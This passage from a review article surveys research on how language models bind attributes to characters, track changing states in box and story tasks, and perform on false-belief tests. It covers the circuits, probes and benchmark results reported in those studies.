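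Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to swaps on Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups. They ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions and held out some combinations for testing. They measured agreement with a similarity score that is 1 when two probability distributions are identical. The combined model averaged 0.95, which the paper reports as 95% agreement. This figure measures the similarity of whole distributions over the 20 candidates, not the share of correct answers. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from a uniform distribution over all groups.

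The width of the bell curve matters, since replacing the curve with a single spike at the predicted position lowered the combined model's score to about 0.85. Leaving out the lexical term hardly mattered when the answer came first in its group (0.94) but lowered the score to 0.75 when it came last. Leaving out the reflexive term had the opposite effect, with scores of 0.69 when the answer came first and 0.92 when it came last. The formula is still only a summary of behaviour, because the mechanisms also affect one another. For example, the lexical signal is stronger when it and the positional signal point to nearby positions.

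Real stories have other sentences between the facts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler that mentions no entities between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the list, except the first one. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

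### Facts that change

The facts in these texts never change once stated. In the keys story, however, Ben moves the keys, so a model that retrieves the first container bound to them gets their location wrong.

Kim and Schuster (*Entity Tracking in Language Models*, 2023) designed the task that many later studies use. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". If Box 2 starts with an apple and someone moves a book into it, the right answer is the apple and the book.

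Kim and Schuster designed their task to block shortcuts that had inflated an earlier result, in which probes seemed to recover the contents of beakers from a model's activations after a series of pourings. They found that in 87.6% of cases the beaker had either kept its initial contents or ended up empty. On the remaining cases, the probes were right only 3.1% of the time.

In the box task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description. Only the GPT-3.5 models, whose training data included a lot of code, did better than a strong random baseline. One of them, text-davinci-003, became less accurate as more operations affected a box, but still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open-weight models and again found that training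 on code helped.

Results are better for stories about ordinary objects. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests models and 48 people on short narratives in which, for example, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. They had to say where the object ended up, and people had 40 seconds to read each story. When answers were written, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects and interleaved moves. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, stayed near 100%. When the test was to prefer the right continuation over a wrong one, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched people. Giving the objects nonsense names barely changed the scores, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually go.

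The 2023 failures therefore reflected the task's format as well as the models of the time. Drożdż and Heilbron could not determine whether training on code helps, because the small models they tested had also been trained on some code.

### A circuit for finding what a box contains

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified the attention heads Llama-7B uses to answer questions about the contents of seven boxes. Their task included no operations that changed the contents, so it tested only retrieval. They used path patching, which replaces the signal one head sends to another with the signal from a scrambled text. If this makes the right answer much less likely, the connection matters.

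The resulting circuit, a set of components that together perform the task, has 72 heads in four groups. The first group, at the first mention of a box's label, collects information about the phrase the label appears in. The second, at the label in the question, detects the position of the correct object. The third passes that position to the final token, and the fourth uses it to attend to the object and fetch its name. When the output of every other head was replaced with its average, the circuit scored 0.66, the same as the full model. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero.

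Llama-7B models with extra training on arithmetic reached an accuracy of 0.82, yet the same circuit accounted for nearly 90% of their performance. When Prakash and colleagues took the output of the heads that fetch the object's name in these models and copied it into the original Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the same level. The extra training had strengthened the existing mechanism, mostly at its last step.

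### Combining many changes

A series of changes poses a problem that simple retrieval does not, because later changes can depend on earlier ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this problem in isolation by training GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of a few objects after up to 100 rearrangements.

The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one by one. Li and colleagues found no sign of it. Some models used an associative scan, which combines neighbouring changes into larger ones. Given four rearrangements $a_0$ to $a_3$, it works out

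$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

One layer combines the rearrangements in pairs, and the next combines the results. After $\ell$ layers, the activation at a token holds the net effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. Three layers are enough for eight rearrangements, whereas applying them one at a time would take about eight layers.

Other models first used their early layers to determine whether the whole sequence of rearrangements was equivalent to an even or an odd number of two-object swaps. With three objects, this rules out half of the six possible orders. The models then used a version of the scan to choose among the rest. Which method a model learned could depend on incidental details such as the order of its training examples.

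Both methods worked perfectly up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. Models that used the parity shortcut usually failed sooner. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method to follow situations in natural language.

### What a model does with "put" and "remove"

In the box task, language models seem to gather the contents of the box named in the question rather than keep a running inventory of all the boxes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code. They trained linear probes on its activations at the last token before the answer. Probes for where each object was, regardless of which box the question named, were right less than 30% of the time on objects the text had mentioned, while probes for whether an object was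 in the named box were right almost 90% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a running inventory in the phrases that describe the operations, but did not find one. If the model applied one change after another, the contents of a box before its latest change would appear in earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the texts differ. In the box task, every operation names its object, so the model can collect the names directly at the end without combining anything.

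For "put", the model uses the same subspace of order information as for the opening description, though partly through different heads. For "remove", the model tags the object's token, which makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag, the model listed the object again. Their probes could also read from the box's number that the object had left that particular box, but erasing this information had no effect. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

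This is good enough in the standard task because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations and tested each with 300 texts. The scores measure how often the model wrongly left out an object that was still in the box.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
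| Two objects with the same name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and only the one in Box 0 goes | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| An object that comes back | The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Erasing the tag in one layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures of the first two kinds. It worked less well for objects that come back, especially in the smaller model, because the model also has to track that "put" came after "remove". The larger model almost never failed on these objects, so some models can take order into account, though the tag alone cannot. If Anna and Ben each have a letter and Anna burns hers, such a tag could make a model treat Ben's letter as gone too.

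### The rebinding circuit

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an update. In its main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then gives an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

They compared two accounts. Under a global state update, the model rewrites the facts as soon as it reads the swap, so that its activations now connect Box R with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. Under retrieval-conditioned rebinding, it leaves the original facts unchanged, keeps a trace of the swap, and applies it only when a question depends on it. Suppose the pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. After a swap of pairs $i$ and $j$, the model looks for ID $j$ when asked about the box in pair $i$, and for ID $i$ when asked about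 the box in pair $j$. For any other box, it still looks for that box's own ID.

Box R has ID 0. After the swap, a question about Box R leads the model to retrieve the object with ID 1, which is still the sock.

Interchange interventions on Gemma-2-9B favoured this second account. Information about the sock went from its first mention to the point where the answer was due, without passing through either box. Oh and Demberg also copied activations from a text with a different swap at two places: the full stop after the swap instruction and the colon just before the answer. Copying the activation at the full stop affected only the answer about one box, but it should have changed the answers about every box if the model had already rewritten all the facts there. Copying the activation at the colon had a larger effect, and on the answers about all the boxes. The swap sentence thus leaves some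 information behind, but the question triggers the update. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to identify the attention heads that carry it out. They started from the roles in Prakash and colleagues' circuit and added a stage for the swap. Removing the heads that contributed little left 38 of the model's 672.

| Role | Heads left in Gemma-2-9B | What they do |
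|---|---|---|
| Binding anchor | 0 | Write the box's identity at its mention |
| Swap position transmitter | 1 | Passes on the information about the swap |
| Position updater | 9 | Attend to the box whose ID now applies |
| Dereferencer | 17 | Use the new ID to choose where to look for the object |
| Answer retriever | 11 | Attend to the object and make its name more likely |

The circuit alone scored 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. It needed no binding anchors, possibly because the residual stream already contained the information they would have added.

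The dereferencers are central to redirecting the search. Oh and Demberg showed this by copying only the heads' attention patterns, meaning where they looked and not what they found there, from a text in which the right answer was the first object listed. With the dereferencers' patterns in place, the model strongly favoured the rabbit, the first object in the original text. Copying the patterns from a text with different objects but the same structure as the original did almost nothing. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues call this use of a copied reference to find an earlier token a lookback.

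They also tested whether a dereferencer finds its target by matching the ID in its query with the IDs in the keys. When they shifted the query towards another pair's ID, the head's attention moved to that pair in 47% of cases. Shifting the IDs in the keys did the same in 31% of cases. If the head matches IDs, making both changes should restore the match, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the marks on both names and countries. With both changes, attention switched in only 12% of cases, close to the 6% for a random change. The two changes cancelled less completely in the final answer, which still moved somewhat towards the wrong object.

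The mechanism is less uniform in other models. Gemma-3-12B showed the same matching pattern, but its attention shifts were only about a tenth as large. In two Llama 3 models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both the query and the keys did not restore the match, so these models seem to carry the binding mostly in the keys. The smaller, Llama-3.2-3B, answered only 71% of questions correctly even with a single swap and three boxes. The experiments did not cover repeated swaps of the same box, combinations with "put" and "remove", or real stories. Tests with a single swap can't establish whether the circuit could apply two changes in the right order.

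Leaving old facts in place could help a model track characters' false beliefs. If the same mechanism handles the keys story, "drawer" remains bound to the keys after Ben moves them. The model would apply the move to say where the keys are, but would have to ignore it to say where Anna thinks they are. Neither Oh and Demberg nor Tang and colleagues studied beliefs, so this is only a possibility.

### Long stories with many changes

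Working out a character's current situation when the question is asked is harder in a long story. The model has to find every change that matters and apply the changes in the right order, instead of reading the situation from one place. Some of those changes will be in the middle of the text, where the positional mechanism is weakest. Similar things may also have happened to other characters, which can cause the same kind of confusion as a general "removed" tag.

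The kind of change affects a model's accuracy as much as the number of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels of difficulty. In the first, a value never changes, such as a character's birthplace. In the second, a new value replaces the old one, as when she moves to another room. In the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when she spends half her money. The fourth includes swaps, as when two characters exchange coats. Recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but on the last two their accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, reaching almost zero on the hardest problems.

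Most changes in stories replace an old value with a new one, which should make them easier for models to track, though the benchmark's texts are far more regular than a novel. Even so, in one standard mathematical idealisation of transformers, there are tasks with replaced values that no transformer can solve for sequences of every length.

Models can avoid part of the problem by writing things down. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step in text helps because the model then has to track changes over shorter stretches. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) has a model that writes long fiction update a description of every character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition after each chapter. The new description replaces the old one, while a separate list keeps past events that may matter later. Even at 100,000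 words, the record covers only about a dozen characters. The model can then read Anna's current situation from a recent passage instead of reconstructing it from every chapter in which something happened to her.

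## Several facts about one character, and several characters at one word

Most experiments on binding give each character only one attribute, or one attribute of each kind. For example, the texts that Feng and colleagues wrote for propositional probes gave each person a country, a food and an occupation, so the type of word was enough to identify the relation. Stories often give a character several attributes of the same kind. If Brad was born in Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit, a mark that only links cities to Brad fits all four, so the model must also keep track of how each city relates to him.

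An appendix to Feng and Steinhardt's paper contains an early test with three terms: a name, a country and a hobby. In "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting", the name alone doesn't determine the hobby, so the model must also use the country. As in their main experiment, swapping the marks on one term made the model give the other answer almost every time, and swapping the marks on a second term restored the original answers. This worked whichever of the three terms the question asked for. Each person had only one hobby, so the test doesn't show how a model separates several facts of the same kind about one character.

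### Cells

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended their earlier work on ordering IDs to this case. They gave every fact two numbers. The entity index is the character's place in the order in which the text introduces characters, and the relation index is the relation's place in the order in which it introduces relations. A cell is one combination of the two, and each cell holds one attribute. One of their stories has these twelve cells:

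| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3: James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Berlin is in cell (2, 2). The hypothesis is that the model's activation at the word "Berlin" records both numbers, and that the model retrieves the city by matching that combination.

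Dai and colleagues wrote 1,000 stories in each of five domains: people and cities, people and their jobs, people and objects, people and their relatives or teachers, and products and the countries that make or ban them. GPT-4o-mini rewrote template sentences as short narratives to vary the wording.

They recorded the activation at each attribute in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then found the subspace that holds the indices with partial least squares regression, which looks for the directions in the activations that vary most closely with a set of labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. When they plotted the attributes along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid, with characters separated one way and relations the other. A regression on the labels 1, 5, 30 and 100 worked nearly as well as one on 1, 2,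 3 and 4, so the activations seem to record order rather than quantity.

In most of these stories, every character's facts come in the same order, so the relation index could just be a count of the facts given so far about the character. Dai and colleagues tested this by shuffling the facts about the second and third characters and leaving the first character's alone. If the index represents the kind of fact instead, a city that Gary loves should keep relation index 3 even when the story mentions it first. Directions learned from the shuffled stories predicted the indices in the original ones, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. The fit is good but no longer near-perfect, so word order may still contribute.

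The relation index also reflects meaning. In some stories Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In the subspace, the points for coach and editor lay close together, as did those for guard and student.

### Moving an attribute to another cell

To check that the models use these indices, Dai and colleagues asked questions by example, such as "given like Brad to Houston, Gary to". The answer is "Berlin", because Brad lives in Houston and Gary lives in Berlin. The question doesn't name the relation, so the model can't answer by finding a matching phrase in the story. It has to get the relation from "Houston" and the character from "Gary".

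In one experiment they moved the activation at an attribute across the subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha W^{\top}(p - Wh)$$

Here $W$ gives the activation's coordinates in the subspace, $p$ is the target point, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They chose 10,000 points and repeated the procedure for the attributes in 50 stories, each time recording the model's score for the attribute as an answer. The score was highest near the centre of the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly with distance. Some cells were missing from the resulting map, probably because two directions were too few to separate them all. Pushing activations along the subspace also lowered accuracy sharply, while pushing them along a random subspace of the same size had little or no effect.

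Another experiment changed the indices in the question but not in the story. In the example above, raising the relation index at "Houston" from 2 to 3 should change the answer from Berlin to Chicago, which Gary loves. Raising the entity index at "Gary" from 2 to 3 should change the answer to Split, where James lives. Changing either index at the last token of the question should have the same effect. In all five domains and both models, these edits lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Dai and colleagues reported the effect as changes in scores, which show its direction more clearly than they show how often the answer would switch.

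Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, wrote the indices to the last token. Replacing the output of those heads with its average made accuracy drop much faster than doing the same to random heads.

Dai and colleagues did not study how the model assigns the indices while it reads, and their stories are still machine-written. In a collection of real documents with labelled relations, the indices were easier to recover from documents that resembled those used to find the subspace.

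### One entity index for several relations

Within a domain, one entity index serves several relations. A single direction, found by regression, separates Brad's cities from Gary's, whether the city is a birthplace or a place the character dislikes. Changing the entity index in the question also switches the answer to another character's while keeping the relation the same, which would be unlikely if each relation marked characters in its own way.

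Some of the relations in these stories are attitudes. In the job stories, Sean works as a guard, dreams of becoming a builder, and dislikes being a chef. His wish has a cell in the same grid as his current job. But the answer to every question is a job, and no question is about what Sean would do because of his dream. The tagged-facts hypothesis also predicts a shared index, since the index could be a label on four otherwise separate facts.

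It is less certain that the index is the same across different kinds of facts, because each story contains only one kind. Directions learned in one domain predicted the indices unevenly in others. Predictions improved when Dai and colleagues first added the average difference between the two domains' activations as a correction. However, they calculated this difference separately for each cell, so the correction can carry information about the cell. In some cases, the correction alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activations did.

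Feng and colleagues still provide the better evidence here. Their binding subspace came from names and countries but also matched people with foods and occupations in the same text. Dai and colleagues tried their own method on the same model, Tulu-2-13B, with the texts about a nurse and a CEO whose genders the reader has to work out from where they live. From the word for the gender, it identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't, compared with about 93% and 83% for the earlier probes, as read from a chart. However, the new method had the advantage of learning from labelled texts with the same template. In the example that Dai and colleagues give, the two people also come up in the same order both times, so order alone would give the right match.

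### Two characters at one token

The cell experiments read each attribute at its own token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can hold information about more than one character. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", for example, the activations at Bob's sentence might also encode that Alice is tall.

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organized, without stating it outright. For example, one character's breathing falls into the rhythm of distant waves. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at each full stop, in layer 45 of 64.

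An ordinary linear probe assumes that the model always represents a trait in the same way. Their multi-slot probe allows several ways, called slots. It has four classifiers, each of which scores all 15 traits, and a set of weights that determines how much each classifier counts when the probe predicts a particular character's trait at a particular token:

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\right), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\!\left(R_e^{\top} h_t\right)$$

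In this formula, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, and $R_e$ produces the weights for the character in place $e$ of the list. The result, $p_{e,t}$, gives a probability for each trait. Training adjusts the classifiers and weights together, without specifying the purpose of any slot.

Two of the slots took on clear roles. The probe used one for the character the text was describing and the other for the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Both differ from the value slot in research on false beliefs, which holds an attributed value whether it is believed or true.

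The probe was almost always right about the current character and usually right about the preceding one. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable late into the text. Over all these predictions, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, against about 7% for guessing. Predictions about the preceding character make up roughly a fifth of the total, so the gain from a second slot is about what we would expect if that slot made the preceding character's trait readable. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gave similar results.

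The weights of the two slots' classifiers had a correlation of only .11, so "the current character is calm" and "the previous character was calm" look almost unrelated inside the model. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how the traits relate to one another within each slot, for example whether calm is close to patient in both. These patterns would match if the model copied traits into the prior-entity slot by rotating them all together. Their correlation was .34, so the copying does more than rotate the traits.

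The slots follow the order of mention and aren't tied to particular characters. Alice's trait is in the current-entity slot during her own description and in the prior-entity slot during Bob's. To see whether speakers have their own slots, Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The same two slots appeared, with no fixed slot for the user's characters or the assistant's. Another slot held earlier characters described by the current speaker, so it also depended on the position in the conversation. Characters described by the user stayed readable somewhat longer. The results were practically the same when the user or the assistant described themselves.

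### Which questions use the prior-entity slot

To test whether the model uses the information a probe can read in this slot, Bogdan and Lindsey asked four kinds of question, each on 200 short lists of six characters with one trait apiece. One list includes this sequence: Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, and David is brave.

In one text, Bob comes right after Alice and David comes right after Carol, so when asked who came after Alice, the model should answer "Bob". In a second text, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is "David". Bob's and David's sentences are the same in both texts, and only the characters before them change. Copying the activations at these two sentences from the second text into the first moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Most of the effect came from the attention keys, which suggests that the model answers by searching for a token whose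 prior-entity slot contains Alice.

The prior-entity slot also matters when the model has to say whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey used steering because copying activations from a text with a conflict might also have copied a conclusion the model had already reached. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they removed the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. Steering worked only at the input to the MLP layers, so these layers seem to compare the two characters at a single token where both traits are available.

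Questions about one character gave a different result. To test "Is anyone tall?", Bogdan and Lindsey used one text in which Alice is tall and another in which she is funny. Copying the activations at her sentence from the first text into the second made the model more likely to say yes. Copying those at Bob's sentence had virtually no effect, although a probe can read Alice's trait there. Likewise, when the model had to name the tall character, its answer followed changes to the activations at that character's own sentence but not at the sentence after it.

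A probe at Bob's words could thus correctly read Alice's height from a copy that the model doesn't use when asked about her height. These tests don't show whether the model could use the copy if it had to, since the sentence about Alice was always available as a better source.

Information can also be readable in one part of an activation and missing from another. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models to tell who acted on whom, such as whether a doctor treated a nurse or the reverse. The probes were right 97.5% to 98.9% of the time when they used the full activation at the end of the sentence. They were right only 57.3% to 58.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, when they used the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activation that others had proposed as a readable summary of what a model is thinking.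 The high scores held only for pairs of characters that were in the probes' training data. The workspace may still matter, because removing part of it damaged one model's ability to tell who did what. The check on the strength of the steering experiments also failed in all three models.

### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Some sentences force a model to store two characters' facts at one token. Putting two characters in the same sentence isn't enough to do this. Feng and Steinhardt had already used texts such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", in which each person has a separate country and binding IDs work as usual. Bogdan and Lindsey made the characters share a word:

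> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The food comes after both names, so the model had to store both facts at "food" or at a later token. It then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 variations and asked four questions about each. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each word and guessed the other would score 75%, so they did not count scores of 75% or lower as success.

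Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also often gave wrong answers. So did older closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models in the test, succeeded most consistently. Within each model family, the stronger models did better.

Two control conditions tested whether the shared word was the problem. In the separated condition, every fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food". Most models had nearly perfect accuracy. The flipped condition kept the shared word but moved it to the front, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model could store one fact at each name. Accuracy was much higher than in the original condition, though not always as high as in the separated condition.

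The controls support Bogdan and Lindsey's explanation, but they don't fully rule out that some of the difficulty comes from parsing the sentence. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is an unusual construction, and both controls replace it with a more familiar one. Bogdan and Lindsey also didn't look inside a model while it did this task, so the link between these failures and the limited use of the prior-entity slot is an inference.

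It is also unclear how the successful models keep the two facts distinct. They might combine each character and verb into a single direction, such as "Alice prepares", and store two of these at the same token. They might put each character and the matching verb in a separate slot, or avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. Models that reason in writing before answering can also first restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which gives each fact its own tokens.

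## How well models answer false-belief questions

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how well language models do on false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test, and about what a right answer shows.

### The test and its shortcuts

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 with a story that Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) retell in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. When children were asked where Maxi would look for it, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. The Sally-Anne test and the keys story have the same format, known as unexpected transfer. In the other common format, unexpected contents, a bag labelled "chocolate"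 might contain popcorn, and the question is what someone who has only read the label believes is inside.

A model could answer a false-belief question correctly without working out what anyone believes. If the text only says "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model can copy the only colour mentioned. A model that always repeats the last place mentioned would be wrong about Anna in the keys story, unless the narrator mentioned the drawer last. A model that always names the object's original place would pass every unexpected-transfer test. A model might also recognise the Sally-Anne story from its training data and give the famous answer.

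Careful tests block these shortcuts by using new stories, varying the order in which places appear, and adding true-belief controls, such as the version of the keys story in which Anna watches Ben.

### The dispute of 2023

Kosinski (2023) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. In the first version of the preprint, from February 2023, he reported that the best model, GPT-3.5, performed at about the level of nine-year-old children.

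*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded the same month with small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 had answered questions about both correctly. The table gives the probability it assigned to the wrong answer after each change.

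| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
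| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The errors also depended on the wording of the question. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer when it completed a sentence about which snack Sam was delighted to find, but an accidental double space in the prompt reversed its preference.

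Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine got 100 simple products right but couldn't multiply 213 by 261, we would conclude that it had memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski revised the tasks later in 2023. The new set had 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the contents or places reversed. A model had to answer two prompts about each story, one on the facts and one on the character's belief, and get all 16 answers right. Guessing between two options would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts. Under these stricter rules, scores fell to 20% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score matched that of six-year-old children in earlier studies. Some controls resembled Ullman's changes, such as a cousin telling Sam to ignore the label.

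*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs but struggled to detect social blunders. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this inference could get Sam's belief wrong even if it could reason about beliefs in general.

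### Newer models and altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. They made no mistakes on the Sally-Anne test. Only Grok-3-mini slipped on the second-order version, which concerns what one character thinks another believes.

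Newer models could have seen Ullman's stories in training, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. The models mostly answered correctly when the stories involved misleading labels, trusted friends or phone calls. But all of them failed when an object sat on top of a container, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit when the object was inside a transparent one. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where anyone entering the room could see it. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

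Claude got full marks on all ten questions that didn't involve visible objects when written reasoning was switched on, but on only four when it was off. In one case without reasoning, it said that Jake would believe his own misleading label on a box he had just filled with toys, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably but does not give them a new kind of ability. Reasoning also helped on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that some of the characters partly miss, where a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation.

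Models may also score low on stories with more events because they have trouble parsing the text and tracking the state of the story. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) found that scores rose substantially when a formal planning language, which specifies each action's conditions and effects, handled both tasks. The paper concludes that a benchmark solved this way may mainly test parsing and state tracking, so a low score on it is weak evidence of trouble with beliefs.

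Current models differ more on tasks that require action. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21 points below them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. Memorised stories are little help in such a game, but predicting an opponent's next move is a different task from following a character's beliefs in a text.

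### Forty-one open-weight models

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models such as GPT-5, and they usually can't find out how large the models are. For *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 192 passages from an earlier test in which 613 people each completed one passage.

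In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, which vary four things: whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence says that he "thinks" the wine is somewhere or that he "goes to get" it, which place comes up first, and which comes up last. The passage stops just before the place, and the measure is the model's preference between the two possible words:

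$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{garage}) - \log P(\text{fridge})$$

A positive value means that the model favours the garage, which is right only if David missed the move.

Trott and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to what David knows if its log odds differed systematically between the versions where he sees the move and those where he doesn't. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) met this standard. This is a weaker standard than accuracy, because a model could give "fridge" slightly higher odds when David watches and still answer "garage" both times. Average accuracy was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

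Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the same analysis, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect. Seven other models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character knew, but the best was right only 73.4% of the time.

The study also measured how much of people's behaviour the statistics of language could explain. For all 41 models, knowing whether David saw the move considerably improved predictions of people's answers beyond what the model's probabilities could predict, so those probabilities did not capture everything that guided the answers. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. Trott and colleagues take these results as a sign that human reasoning about beliefs may depend on more than exposure to language,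 but their sample left out the strongest closed models.

### What the word "thinks" does

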